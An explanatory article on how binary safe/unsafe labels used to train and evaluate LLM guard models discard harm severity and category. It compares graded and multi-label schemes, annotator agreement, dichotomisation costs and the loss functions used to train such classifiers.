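# Binary safe/unsafe labels and the loss of harm severity and category

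## Binary, multi-label and graded ways of labelling harm

A safety label is a judgement about whether a piece of text is harmful. Online platforms label users' posts, and developers of large language models label the prompts people type and the responses models write. Most systems that moderate language models use a binary label, safe or unsafe. A binary label doesn't record what kind of harm the text involves (a threat, a slur, a leaked home address) or how severe it is.

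*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference in degree with five responses to a request for help building a bomb. The mildest is a refusal. The second discusses the law, the ethics and past attacks, the third describes the process in general terms, the fourth gives detailed step-by-step instructions, and the fifth adds links to supplies and encouragement to go ahead. An annotator with only two labels has to divide these responses into safe and unsafe. If she labels only the refusal safe, the discussion of law and past attacks gets the same label as the detailed instructions. Labelling the first three safe would instead treat the general description as no worse than a refusal.

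### The schemes and how they relate

In a multi-label scheme, the annotator answers a separate yes-or-no question for each harm category, so a text can belong to several categories or none. In a graded scheme, the annotator picks a severity level from an ordered scale such as safe, low, medium and high. This scale is ordinal, which means the levels are ranked but the steps between them may differ in size. Combining the two schemes gives each text one severity level per category. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) does this, scoring every text from 0 to 3 separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

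Yin and colleagues grade responses from 0 (safe) to 4. In their rubric for privacy invasion, discussion is level 1, general instruction level 2, detailed instruction level 3 and actionable instruction level 4. If the same pattern holds for bombs, and if the fifth response also insults a religious group, plausible labels are:

| Response | Binary | Multi-label | Severity level | Vector (violence, hate) |
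|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | safe | none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Discussion of law and history | unsafe | violence | 1 | (1, 0) |
| General description | unsafe | violence | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Detailed instructions | unsafe | violence | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Instructions, supplies, encouragement, insult | unsafe | violence, hate | 4 | (4, 2) |

The vector determines the other columns. Its largest entry is the overall severity level, its non-zero entries are the categories, and any non-zero entry makes the text unsafe. The vector cannot be recovered from the binary column, and the loss can be measured using information theory. Hu and colleagues apply this reduction to 1,250 model responses graded by trained annotators, and 141 are classed as harmful. Of those, 95 are low severity, 39 medium and 7 high, but a binary dataset would give all 141 the same label.

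The cut point is the lowest severity level that annotators or dataset builders call unsafe. In the table it is level 1. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sort prompts and responses into five severity tiers (benign, low, moderate, high, extreme) and derive three sets of binary labels from them. The strict set counts only benign content as safe, the moderate set also allows low, and the loose set allows everything up to and including moderate. Half the items are benign and the other tiers are equally large, so the share of the same texts labelled unsafe is 50% in the strict set, 37.5% in the moderate set and 25% in the loose set. Datasets with only binary labels seldom make their cut point clear, and Yin and colleagues point out that a response can count as safe in one dataset and unsafe in another.

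A single safe/unsafe verdict can hide which test of harm was applied, as well as severity and category. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) argue in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* that many benchmark labels mix different tests: offensive wording, harmful intent, and detail that a reader could act on. For example, a news report can quote a slur without harmful intent, and instructions for a crime can be usable even when they are worded politely and neutrally. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 95% of the unsafe items under the merged label, but only 43% of those that were unsafe for actionable detail. The gap is wide, although the 43% is approximate because the separate labels came from another model's scores and a set of fixed rules.

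### Where the labels go

Developers use safety labels to train guard models. A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels the prompts sent to another model or the responses it gives. Training pushes the guard model's output towards the label on each example.

A trained guard can usually supply a score as well as a verdict. When a guard is about to write "safe" or "unsafe", it holds a raw number (a logit, *z*) for each word, and Ding and colleagues follow earlier work in converting the pair into a probability:

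p(unsafe) = exp(*z*_unsafe) / (exp(*z*_unsafe) + exp(*z*_safe))

Logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a 0.73 probability that the text is unsafe. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores at or above it. It would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

Dataset builders fix the cut point when they make the labels, whereas the operator chooses the threshold at deployment and can change it quickly. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 means the system blocks only the texts with the highest scores, but these are not necessarily the most severe, because the guard learned what "unsafe" means from labels with the old cut point. Operators usually want to control how severe a text must be before the system blocks it. Ding and colleagues therefore train their own guard to give a severity score from 0 to 100, and suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and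 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

Developers also use labels to compute rewards, the numbers that reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise. A developer can reward a chatbot for each response that a guard model labels safe and penalise it for each one labelled unsafe. Rewards can use finer labels too. Ding and colleagues train their guard model with a reward of plus or minus 1 for the harm category and between −2 and +2 for the severity score, depending on how close the score is to the target.

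Finally, labels serve as the answer key in benchmarks. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are unsafe, and a guard flags 12 responses, 8 of them correctly. It has made 4 false positives (safe content flagged as unsafe) and 2 false negatives (unsafe content let through). Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, 8 out of 10 or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 8 out of 12 or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

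F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Plain accuracy would be 94%, which sounds better than it is, because a guard that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

Hu and colleagues had this problem with a grader built on GPT-5. It made 5,000 decisions, one per category for each of 1,250 responses, and 93.4% were right. But only 146 of the labels were harmful. The grader found 70 of them and raised 233 false alarms, giving a recall of 0.48, a precision of 0.23 and an F1 of 0.31.

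All three measures give every unsafe item equal weight. In the same data, Hu and colleagues examined a rule that reviews a response only if its prompt was harmful. The rule misses 32 of the 141 harmful responses, for a recall of 0.77. Of those misses, 29 are low severity, 3 are medium and none is high. Recall would still be 0.77 if the 32 misses had included all seven high-severity responses.

Evaluations often reduce a guard's finer outputs to binary labels before scoring them. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares seven guard models by F1 after mapping every non-binary judgement to the benchmark's own labels, including the output of Qwen3Guard, which has a third label, "controversial". Such a comparison gives a guard no credit for distinguishing a mild violation from a grave one.

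### Schemes in current use

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, comes closest to the full vector. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, it rates text from 0 to 7 for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and one text can fall under several categories. The examples for violence include a review of toy water guns (level 0), a remark that some people need a slap (level 3) and a bomb threat against a hospital (level 7). Customers can ask for a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels into 0, 2, 4 and 6. The service rates images only on the shorter scale. Hu and colleagues merge the levels in the same way and call the resulting four safe, low, medium and high.

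Customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform set a level for each category separately, so a children's game could block violence from low upwards while a military history forum blocks it only at high. (The documentation from Microsoft describes the low setting as the "least restrictive", although it flags the most content. The descriptions of low and high seem to have been swapped.)

Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, gives a binary verdict plus categories. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the first line of output reads "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The fourteen codes run from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). For the fifth bomb response, the guard might return "unsafe" and "S1,S10", where S10 is hate. The output has no severity level, so a violation of S6 (specialised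 financial, medical or legal advice) produces the same first line as a violation of S9 (weapons of mass destruction), although the stakes are very different. Developers can change what a category covers by rewriting its description in the prompt, but this does not add a severity scale within the category.

Other systems return a separate probability for each category. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen categories and returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category, and a score from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. The category list provides some grading, with "harassment/threatening" beside "harassment" and "violence/graphic" beside "violence". OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies rather than to block content automatically. It warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful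 content, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration when the model changes.

GLiGuard, a small guard model from Fastino Labs, computes two probabilities that sum to one for its safe/unsafe verdict. It computes the probability of each harm category independently, so violence can score 0.9 and hate 0.7 on the same text, and it reports every category that reaches 0.5. If it reports any harm category, the final verdict is unsafe, even if the binary classifier labelled the text safe.

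### Probability, severity and real harm

A score between 0 and 1 can represent at least three things: the probability that the content violates a policy, the severity of the violation, or the probability that somebody gets hurt.

Moderation research usually starts from the probability of a violation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that content violates a given policy and then applying a threshold. This definition does not include severity. The filters in Google's Gemini API also use probability rather than severity. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A classifier might give the first a higher probability of being unsafe, although many readers would find the second more severe.

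Google's cloud platform scores the probability of harm separately from its severity. In a sample output in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked response has a probability of 0.95 (high) for dangerous content and a severity of 0.43 (medium). By default, the platform's API blocks on either score, but its web console uses only the probability. Setting "block only high" in code can therefore produce a different filter from choosing the matching option in the console.

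Amazon and Microsoft use "severity" to mean different things. Amazon Web Services' *Score definitions* defines a "severity score" as how strongly content matches the description of a category, and states that it does not measure the model's certainty. Microsoft uses severity for the consequences of showing the content. A textbook playground insult is severe in the first sense but not the second, because it matches the definition of an insult perfectly but does little damage.

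The harm a response causes depends on much that is outside its text. The fifth bomb response is equally severe whoever reads it, but whether anyone builds a bomb depends on the reader, the materials they can get and what they could already find online. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) try to estimate these outside factors directly in *SafetyAnalyst*. For each prompt, a language model lists who could be affected if a chatbot complied, which actions could harm or benefit them, and what effects could follow. It then labels each effect for likelihood, extent and immediacy. For a question about what instigated the Rwandan genocide, the model lists two harmful effects on the user under violence and extremism, both with low likelihood. The first is minor, immediate emotional changes that pass, and the second is significant emotional changes that come later and persist. These are a model's guesses,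 and nobody has checked them against what happened to users.

SafetyAnalyst multiplies a weight for the type of action by weights for likelihood, extent and immediacy, then adds up the results over all effects, subtracting benefits from harms. Li and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced the labels of 500 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Low-likelihood effects received weights near zero. Fitting to binary labels also reduced the four grades of extent to two in effect, because minor harms counted for almost nothing and significant, substantial and major harms all received the same weight.

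## What merging the labels discards, and how much of it was reliable

When dataset builders merge harm categories and severity levels into one binary label, they lose grades of harm more directly than SafetyAnalyst did. This loses little reliable information if annotators couldn't grade harm consistently, so agreement between annotators matters as much as the number of distinctions removed.

### The merger as a function

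Suppose a text has a severity level *s_k* in each harm category *k*, and the dataset builder sets a cut point *c_k* for each category. The binary label is then:

label = unsafe if *s_k* ≥ *c_k* for at least one category *k*; otherwise safe

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the strictest version of this rule. Its method trains a chatbot to be helpful while limiting harm, and it needs a safety label for every question-and-answer pair. Crowdworkers consider 14 categories of potential harm and label a pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. An answer that poses a slight risk in one category therefore gets the same label as one that poses grave risks in five.

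The function maps many vectors to the same label. With four categories and levels from 0 to 3, a text can have any of 4⁴ = 256 vectors. If every cut point is 1, only the all-zero vector is labeled "safe" and the other 255 are labeled "unsafe". Raising every cut point to 2 makes 16 vectors "safe" and 240 "unsafe".

No later step that starts from the binary label alone can undo the merging. It receives one of two inputs, so it can return at most two different outputs and has to treat all 255 unsafe vectors alike. Someone who knew how common each vector was could work out the average severity of an unsafe text, but would have to assign that average to every unsafe text. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

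Annotating the original texts again can recover severity, but it also introduces the new annotator's errors. Ding and colleagues wanted severity scores for two public datasets with binary safety labels, so they had a language model grade every text using a scoring rubric.

### The loss in bits and the loss in harm

Take 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 200 are unsafe. The unsafe ones spread evenly over four exclusive categories and three severity levels, which makes 12 equally common kinds of harm. Entropy measures, in bits, how much a reader learns on average from one label. For the binary label it is

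−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits

The full label contains the same 0.72 bits as the binary label, plus the information needed to tell the 12 kinds of harm apart. That information is log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits for each unsafe response (2 for the category and 1.58 for the severity level). One response in five is unsafe, so it adds an average of 0.2 × 3.58 = 0.72 bits per response, which matches the binary label's 0.72 by coincidence. The total is 1.44 bits, and the binary label keeps half of it.

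Merging three severity levels loses the most information when they are equally common, as in the invented example, where telling them apart takes 1.58 bits per harmful response. In the data of Hu and colleagues, it takes 1.11 bits, because most of the 141 harmful responses were low severity. But this measure, entropy, depends only on how often each label occurs. It would be the same if the counts for low and high severity were swapped, although an operator would care a great deal about the difference.

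Binary labels can hide large differences in the severity of harm. Suppose a mild harm scores 1 and a severe one scores 100. Two datasets each contain 1,000 responses, and the same 200 rows are labeled unsafe in both. If those 200 responses are all mild in dataset A and all severe in dataset B, the total harm is 200 in A and 20,000 in B. The label columns are still identical, and so is every statistic computed from them, including the 20% unsafe rate.

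The ratio of 100 is an assumption, and it limits the gap in total harm to a hundredfold. A much less extreme dataset, with 190 mild responses and 10 severe ones, still has a total harm of 1,190, about six times that of A.

### The cost of dichotomising a scale

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the same step for decades, mostly in psychology, where researchers often split a numerical scale into "high" and "low". They call this dichotomising. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out what it does to a correlation. Suppose severity and some outcome, such as the number of users who report a post, both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of *r*. If a researcher replaces severity with a yes-or-no variable, the correlation shrinks to

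*r* × *h* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of cases on one side of the cut and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. The multiplier is largest when the cut is in the middle:

| Where the cut falls | Share above the cut | Multiplier for the correlation | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 0.76 | 58% |
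| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 0.66 | 44% |
| 1.28 standard deviations above | 10% | 0.58 | 34% |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 7% | 0.52 | 27% |

A correlation of 0.50 would fall to 0.40 after a median split, and to 0.29 if only the top 10% counted as unsafe. Weaker correlations take more data to detect. In Cohen's example, the correlation is 0.30 and the sample has 80 cases. A standard significance test has a 78% chance of detecting the correlation on the full scale, but only a 57% chance after a split at the mean. On the full scale, 50 cases would give the same 57% chance, so the split wastes 30 of the 80. Splitting one standard deviation above the mean wastes about 55% of a sample, and splitting both variables at their means wastes about 60%.

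MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) show the effect with simulated data in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. They drew 50 observations from a population with a true correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30, which was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). A median split on one variable reduced it to 0.21, which was no longer significant (*p* = 0.15). Splitting both variables reduced it to 0.06.

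Dichotomising can also create spurious effects. In another of their simulations, two predictors were correlated, but the second had a coefficient of exactly zero in a regression that included both. After both were split at the median, the second had a significant effect, because the split version of the first no longer accounted for everything the original had explained. The same could happen to a researcher who tests whether long responses draw more complaints and controls for the "unsafe" label instead of severity. If severe responses also tend to be long, the regression would attribute some of the effect of severity to length.

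These multipliers assume normal distributions, but harm isn't normally distributed. Cohen expected the multipliers to be 1% to 15% higher in real data, and acknowledged that dichotomising can strengthen a correlation in data constructed to be extremely skewed or step-shaped. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002), which otherwise argues against dichotomising, accepts it when the variable is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear. Safety data are very skewed. Of the 1,250 responses that Hu and colleagues studied, 1,109 were at level 0.

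The multiplier can still be calculated for such data. If the outcome rises linearly with severity, the multiplier equals the correlation between the severity scale and the binary label. For the 1,250 responses, it is 0.91 if low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, so the binary label is a good stand-in for severity. If the three levels count as 1, 10 and 100 instead, the multiplier is 0.35. The case against binary labels in statistical work therefore depends heavily on how much worse severe harm is than mild harm, and it is weak if the steps between levels are about equal.

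### One middle label, two binary datasets

The choice of cut point can change a dataset's binary labels even when the original annotations stay the same. In *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), 12 annotators labeled conversations with language models using 13 harm categories, "safe" and "needs caution". The "needs caution" label let them mark ambiguous cases without calling them unsafe. They used it 3,461 times among the about 26,000 labels in the published breakdown, more than any single harm category.

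The team then fine-tuned the original Llama Guard in two ways, counting "needs caution" as unsafe for the Defensive version and as safe for the Permissive version. The test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 that need caution, so 66% of it is unsafe under the Defensive mapping and 53% under the Permissive one.

Both guards have the same area under the precision-recall curve (0.941), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so they rank the texts about equally well. The Defensive guard has an F1 score of 0.85 and the Permissive guard 0.76. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), the evaluation always counted the ambiguous items as unsafe, which puts the Permissive guard at a disadvantage. Even a guard that followed the Permissive mapping perfectly would miss all 148 of these items and score at most 0.90. The Permissive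 guard scores higher than the Defensive guard on two outside benchmarks, with 0.77 against 0.68 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.68 against 0.64 on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot.

"Needs caution" is also an awkward middle label, because it records an annotator's doubt rather than mild harm. An annotator may be unsure whether a question about mailing a bomb is a joke, but sure that the potential harm is severe if it isn't. Placing such a case between safe and unsafe on a severity scale would be a mistake. Keeping the label separate at least lets later users decide how to treat these cases.

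*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) keeps the "Needs Caution" label in its follow-up dataset, along with the choice between the two readings. Annotators could also assign several categories to one item. To train their guard, however, the team reduced the human labels for each conversation to a binary majority vote, which makes a two-to-one split look the same as a unanimous verdict. "Needs Caution" began as a way to avoid calling ambiguous content unsafe, but the documentation for a later NVIDIA guard, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, lists it as number 13 among the unsafe categories.

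### Whether finer labels are too noisy to keep

MacCallum and colleagues argue that discarding the differences within each half of a split scale is justified only if those differences were mostly error or if discarding them brings a benefit that makes up for the loss. The main objection to graded safety labels is that the differences between levels are mostly error. Two people may agree that a response is unsafe but disagree about whether it is level 2 or level 3, so perhaps the level was never worth recording.

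Cohen told researchers who thought their scales were too crude to keep that splitting a scale leaves its measurement error in place and adds another error, because it gives the same value to cases that differ. His argument is convincing when the scores already exist. It doesn't settle whether to ask annotators for grades at all, since choosing among five levels might make them less careful about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

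The most direct evidence comes from BingoGuardTest, the test set in which Yin and colleagues grade responses from 0 to 4. Six annotators labelled 200 samples, with at least three people on each. Yin and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their result was 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67, and Cohen's kappa between the final label and one randomly chosen annotator was 0.57. Yin and colleagues consider this comparable to the agreement reported for binary labels in other safety datasets. The comparison is loose because the texts and annotators differed, but it gives no sign that grading is much harder than a yes-or-no verdict.

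Fleiss' kappa is a poor measure of agreement on severity levels because it treats every disagreement as equally bad. Choosing level 3 when a colleague chose 4 counts the same as choosing 0. Krippendorff's ordinal alpha penalises distant disagreements more than near ones. Suppose two pairs of annotators each grade 100 responses, and every annotator uses each of the five levels 20 times. Both pairs agree on 60 responses. The first pair's 40 disagreements are all one level apart, half between levels 0 and 1 and half between 2 and 3. The second pair's are all between 0 and 4. Fleiss' kappa is 0.50 for both pairs, while ordinal alpha is about 0.90 for the first and −0.59 for the second.

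| | Near misses | Opposite ends |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Kappa, ignoring order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| Binary kappa, cut point at level 1 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| Binary kappa, cut point at level 2 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Plain kappa can be the same for two raters who nearly always agree on rough severity as for two who contradict each other on 40 responses. In BingoGuardTest, the ordinal measure is higher than plain kappa, as expected if many disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

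The last two rows bear on the objection because merging levels removes a disagreement only when both annotators are on the same side of the cut point. For the near-miss pair, a cut between levels 1 and 2 removes every disagreement, while a cut between 0 and 1 leaves 20 responses with conflicting labels and lowers kappa to 0.38, well below the ordinal scale's 0.90. A one-level disagreement across the cut becomes a complete disagreement between safe and unsafe. Binary labels are therefore reliable when few texts lie near the cut point, but real datasets often have many there. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of their binary training labels because other policies may consider such responses safe.

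Language models used as graders show a similar pattern, often missing the exact label but usually getting the order of severity right. Ding and colleagues had people label 1,000 items from scratch for category and severity and compared three models with them. The best, Doubao-1.6-Pro, agreed with the people on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, while GPT-5 agreed on only 51.8% and 52.8%. Yet the rank correlation between Doubao's 0–100 scores and the human severity tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, where 1 would mean identical order. Ding and colleagues give the same agreement figures as Doubao's for FlexBench, the benchmark they use to show that guards do worse when the cut point moves.

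Ding and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of binary labels. Their texts came with safe/unsafe labels from earlier datasets, which they trusted more than the model's severity scores. They squeezed the scores of texts labelled safe into the range 0 to 40, and the scores of texts labelled unsafe into 40 to 100. This raised agreement with people by about two percentage points on both prompts and responses. The binary labels held some information that the severity scores had missed, so combining the two worked best.

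Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, sorted images, requests and responses into five levels, then asked people which of two items was riskier, so that nobody had to assign an exact level. When the items were one level apart, people picked the higher one in 61.8% of pairs, called it a tie in 22.4% and reversed the order in 15.8%. When the items were at least two levels apart, they picked the higher one in 80.2% and reversed the order in only 5.8%. Again, most of the disagreement is between adjacent levels. However, the levels for requests and responses come from votes by three guard models, with unanimous verdicts at the two ends and split votes in between, so the scale partly measures certainty. A mild insult that all three models flag would land at the top.

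Binarising doesn't guarantee agreement either. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that act as mental health counsellors. A language model grades each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and any grade of 2 or above counts as harmful, although the grading prompt defines 2 as "minimal concern". On 100 conversations, the binary verdicts matched those of two human experts 86.8% and 80.0% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.33 and 0.39.

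Raw agreement can be high while kappa is low because most of the conversations were harmful. A grader that labels nearly every conversation "harmful" will usually match an expert who does the same. Judging by the reported figures, chance alone would produce about 80% agreement with the first expert, and kappa measures only agreement beyond that level. The experts could also answer "neutral", but Lee and colleagues dropped those cases from the calculation, so the real disagreement near the cut point is probably larger than reported.

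Lee and colleagues also had a second language model judge the same counsellor replies. The two models agreed on the binary verdict between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on which chatbot had written the replies. For five of the eight chatbots, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in how the chatbots behave. Those differences might explain why agreement varies between chatbots, but they hardly explain why two judges so often reach opposite verdicts on the same reply. Harm in counselling is often subtle, and asking for a yes-or-no answer doesn't make it easier to detect.

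Graders can agree that a text is unsafe but disagree about its category. Suppose three graders call a text unsafe, one for violence, one for harassment and one for hate. A binary vote would keep the text and hide the disagreement. In the *AEGIS2.0* dataset, where three language models judge the responses, the text would be labeled unsafe and carry all three categories. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) would discard it, because it keeps an item only if at least two of three models choose exactly the same category. This rule, adopted to remove ambiguous cases, excluded 4.8% of the generated financial, medical and legal samples. Some of the excluded samples may not be noise, since a text can be violent, harassing and hateful at once, and a scheme with one category per text turns that overlap into a disagreement.

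The evidence so far supports treating severity levels as rough ranks, but gives much less support for fine distinctions between adjacent levels. An annotation team that doubts its middle levels could merge levels 2 and 3 and still distinguish mild violations from grave ones.

### What finer labels cost to collect

The other justification that MacCallum and colleagues allow is a benefit that outweighs the loss, and for safety datasets the obvious benefit is saving money. Graded labels need a rubric for every category, trained annotators and someone to settle disputes. In FlexBench, annotators labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch, and about 90 when they corrected a category and severity level that a language model had proposed. At those rates, a single pass over 4,000 items takes 160 hours from scratch and about 44 with the model's proposals.

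Correcting suggested labels takes less work than labelling from scratch, but it gives weaker evidence of agreement because people may accept a label when they would have chosen another. Choi and colleagues report kappas of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses between their model-made labels and experts, far higher than any in BingoGuardTest or MHSafeEval. The experts were co-authors with banking experience who audited existing labels, and they covered only the financial part of the dataset. They found little to correct, but they might not have produced the same labels on their own.

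Yin and colleagues saved money in another way, by fine-tuning a separate language model to write responses at each of the four harmful levels. They labeled each training response with the level of the model that wrote it. People checked the few hundred examples per level that started the process and all 988 items in the test set. The training labels are cheap, but their accuracy depends on how well the models write at the intended level.

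Rankings are another option. In Safe RLHF, annotators label each of two answers to the same prompt safe or unsafe, then choose the less harmful one. If both are unsafe, the ranking still records which is worse, and annotators don't have to learn a five-level rubric. The ranking doesn't record how much worse, and it doesn't compare answers to different prompts.

Whatever the method, a team with graded labels can convert them to binary ones at any cut point in seconds, as Ding and colleagues did for three cut points, but a team with only binary labels has to annotate the texts again to use a different one. If a team expects its policy to change, or expects others to reuse its data, graded labels may well cost less overall, even though they cost more to collect at first.

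### Whether a level means the same in every category

Even perfect agreement on severity levels would not show whether level 3 for profanity is as bad as level 3 for weapons. Yin and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of their 11 topics, all based on the same seven dimensions, such as whether a response discusses harm or gives instructions for it, whether it affects individuals or whole groups, and how graphic it is. For privacy, going from level 3 to level 4 also means going from individual to collective impact. The levels therefore have a similar structure in every topic, but they are not necessarily equally harmful. A detailed guide to insulting people can get the same level as a detailed guide to building a weapon.

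Agreement figures don't show whether severity levels are equivalent across categories. A kappa of 0.53 measures how consistently annotators apply the rubrics, and they could apply all 11 perfectly without comparing one topic with another. Taking the largest entry of a severity vector as the overall level, as in the bomb example, assumes that equivalence. A better test would be the one Wang and colleagues used, with pairs drawn deliberately from different categories. If people regularly judged a level 2 weapons response worse than a level 4 profanity response, the two scales would need different weights before anyone could combine them.

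Binary labels still require comparing the severity of harms across categories. The dataset builder has to choose a cut point for each category, which determines how much profanity and how much information about weapons count as unsafe. The builder usually doesn't write this comparison down, and a user can't see it or change it, whereas a user who disagrees with the weights in a graded dataset can change them.

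## What a classifier learns from each kind of label

A dataset builder's cut points start to affect users when a classifier learns them. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is on each training example. If the labels are binary, the loss function treats two texts with the same label the same way, however different their harms are.

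### Loss functions for binary and graded labels

Classifiers with binary labels usually train on binary cross-entropy. The classifier computes a raw score *z* for a text and converts it into a probability, *p* = σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). With *y* = 1 for unsafe and *y* = 0 for safe, the loss is

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

The gradient of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*, and it determines how strongly training pushes the score up or down. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.73 to both a general description of bomb-making and a full guide with a list of suppliers. If both are labelled unsafe, both gradients are −0.27, and training pushes both scores up equally.

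With binary labels, the size of the gradient from each text depends on how far the classifier's score is from the label, not on how harmful the text is. Severe texts are often easier to recognise, so binary training can produce larger gradients for mild ones. An unsafe text that already scores 0.99 has a gradient of −0.01, while a borderline one at 0.55 has a gradient of −0.45.

A multi-label classifier predicts a probability *p_k* for each harm category and is trained on the sum of the binary losses. The gradient for each category is *p_k* − *y_k*, so training on a religious insult labeled only as hate raises the hate score and lowers the violence score. The labels still don't record severity, so a slur and a call for murder produce the same gradient for hate if the classifier gives them the same hate probability.

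The simplest way to train on severity levels is to treat them as separate answers, as in a multiple-choice question. But ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct answer. If the correct level is 4, the loss is the same whether the classifier puts most of the probability on level 3 or on level 0.

The cumulative ordinal model uses the order. The classifier computes a single severity score *f*(*x*) for a text *x* and learns a rising series of boundaries θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄:

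P(severity ≥ *k*) = σ(*f*(*x*) − θ_*k*)

This method turns a label from 0 to 4 into four yes-or-no questions: is the text at least level 1, at least level 2, and so on. For a level 2 text, the answers are yes, yes, no, no. Each question has its own binary cross-entropy loss, and the gradient of the total loss with respect to *f*(*x*) is the sum of the four predicted probabilities minus the true level.

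Another option is regression, which predicts severity as a number *s* and usually minimises the squared error (*f*(*x*) − *s*)², whose gradient is 2(*f*(*x*) − *s*). The following table compares the gradients for an invented text whose current score is 1, with boundaries at 0, 1, 2 and 3. A negative gradient means training raises the score.

| True level | Binary, cut point at level 1 | Cumulative ordinal | Regression |
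|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.73 | +1.62 | +2 |
| 1 | −0.27 | +0.62 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.27 | −0.38 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −1.38 | −4 |
| 4 | −0.27 | −2.38 | −6 |

The binary loss pushes up the scores of texts at levels 1 to 4 equally. The regression and ordinal losses lower or keep the score of a level 1 text and sharply raise the score of a level 4 text. With regression, the dataset builder must decide how far apart the levels are. Numbering them 0 to 4 makes every step equal, while numbering them 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would let the most severe examples dominate training. The ordinal model needs only the order of the levels and learns the boundaries from the data. But it assumes that one score can separate safe from mild as well as serious from extreme, which may not hold if different features of the text matter at each step.

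### Ordinal heads in LionGuard 2

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) combine binary, multi-label and graded labels in LionGuard 2, a small classifier that Singapore's government uses to moderate text. An OpenAI embedding model converts each text into 3,072 numbers. LionGuard 2 trains only the network on top of that model, whose shared layers lead to seven outputs. Six outputs cover harm categories and the seventh gives a safe/unsafe verdict. The network has 0.85 million parameters and retrains in under two minutes without a graphics processor.

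Four of the categories have two severity levels. For hateful content, level 1 is discriminatory remarks and level 2 is hate speech, such as a call for violence against a religious group. The head returns two probabilities:

*p*₁ = P(level ≥ 1) and *p*₂ = P(level ≥ 2)

The targets are (0, 0) for a harmless text, (1, 0) for a discriminatory remark and (1, 1) for hate speech. If the head returns (0.8, 0.4), the gradients are (−0.2, −0.6) when the text is hate speech and (−0.2, +0.4) when it is a discriminatory remark. The first gradient is the same for both texts, as it would be in a binary classifier, but the second has opposite signs, so the second output learns to separate them.

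The second probability should never exceed the first, because any text that reaches level 2 has also reached level 1. The cumulative model guarantees this because both probabilities use the same score and the boundaries are ordered. LionGuard 2 gives each output its own weights, which lets the two outputs respond to different features of the text, but its formula alone doesn't guarantee that the second probability stays at or below the first.

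All seven heads train together with equally weighted binary cross-entropy. Tan and colleagues kept the separate binary safe/unsafe head because it raised F1, but don't say by how much. The heads can contradict each other. Across five benchmarks with 43,075 texts, the binary head flagged 4.2% of texts that no category head flagged, and passed 0.7% that at least one category head flagged. On a benchmark in Singlish, Singapore's local form of English, the binary head alone flagged 10%. A moderator would see those texts marked unsafe with no category to explain why.

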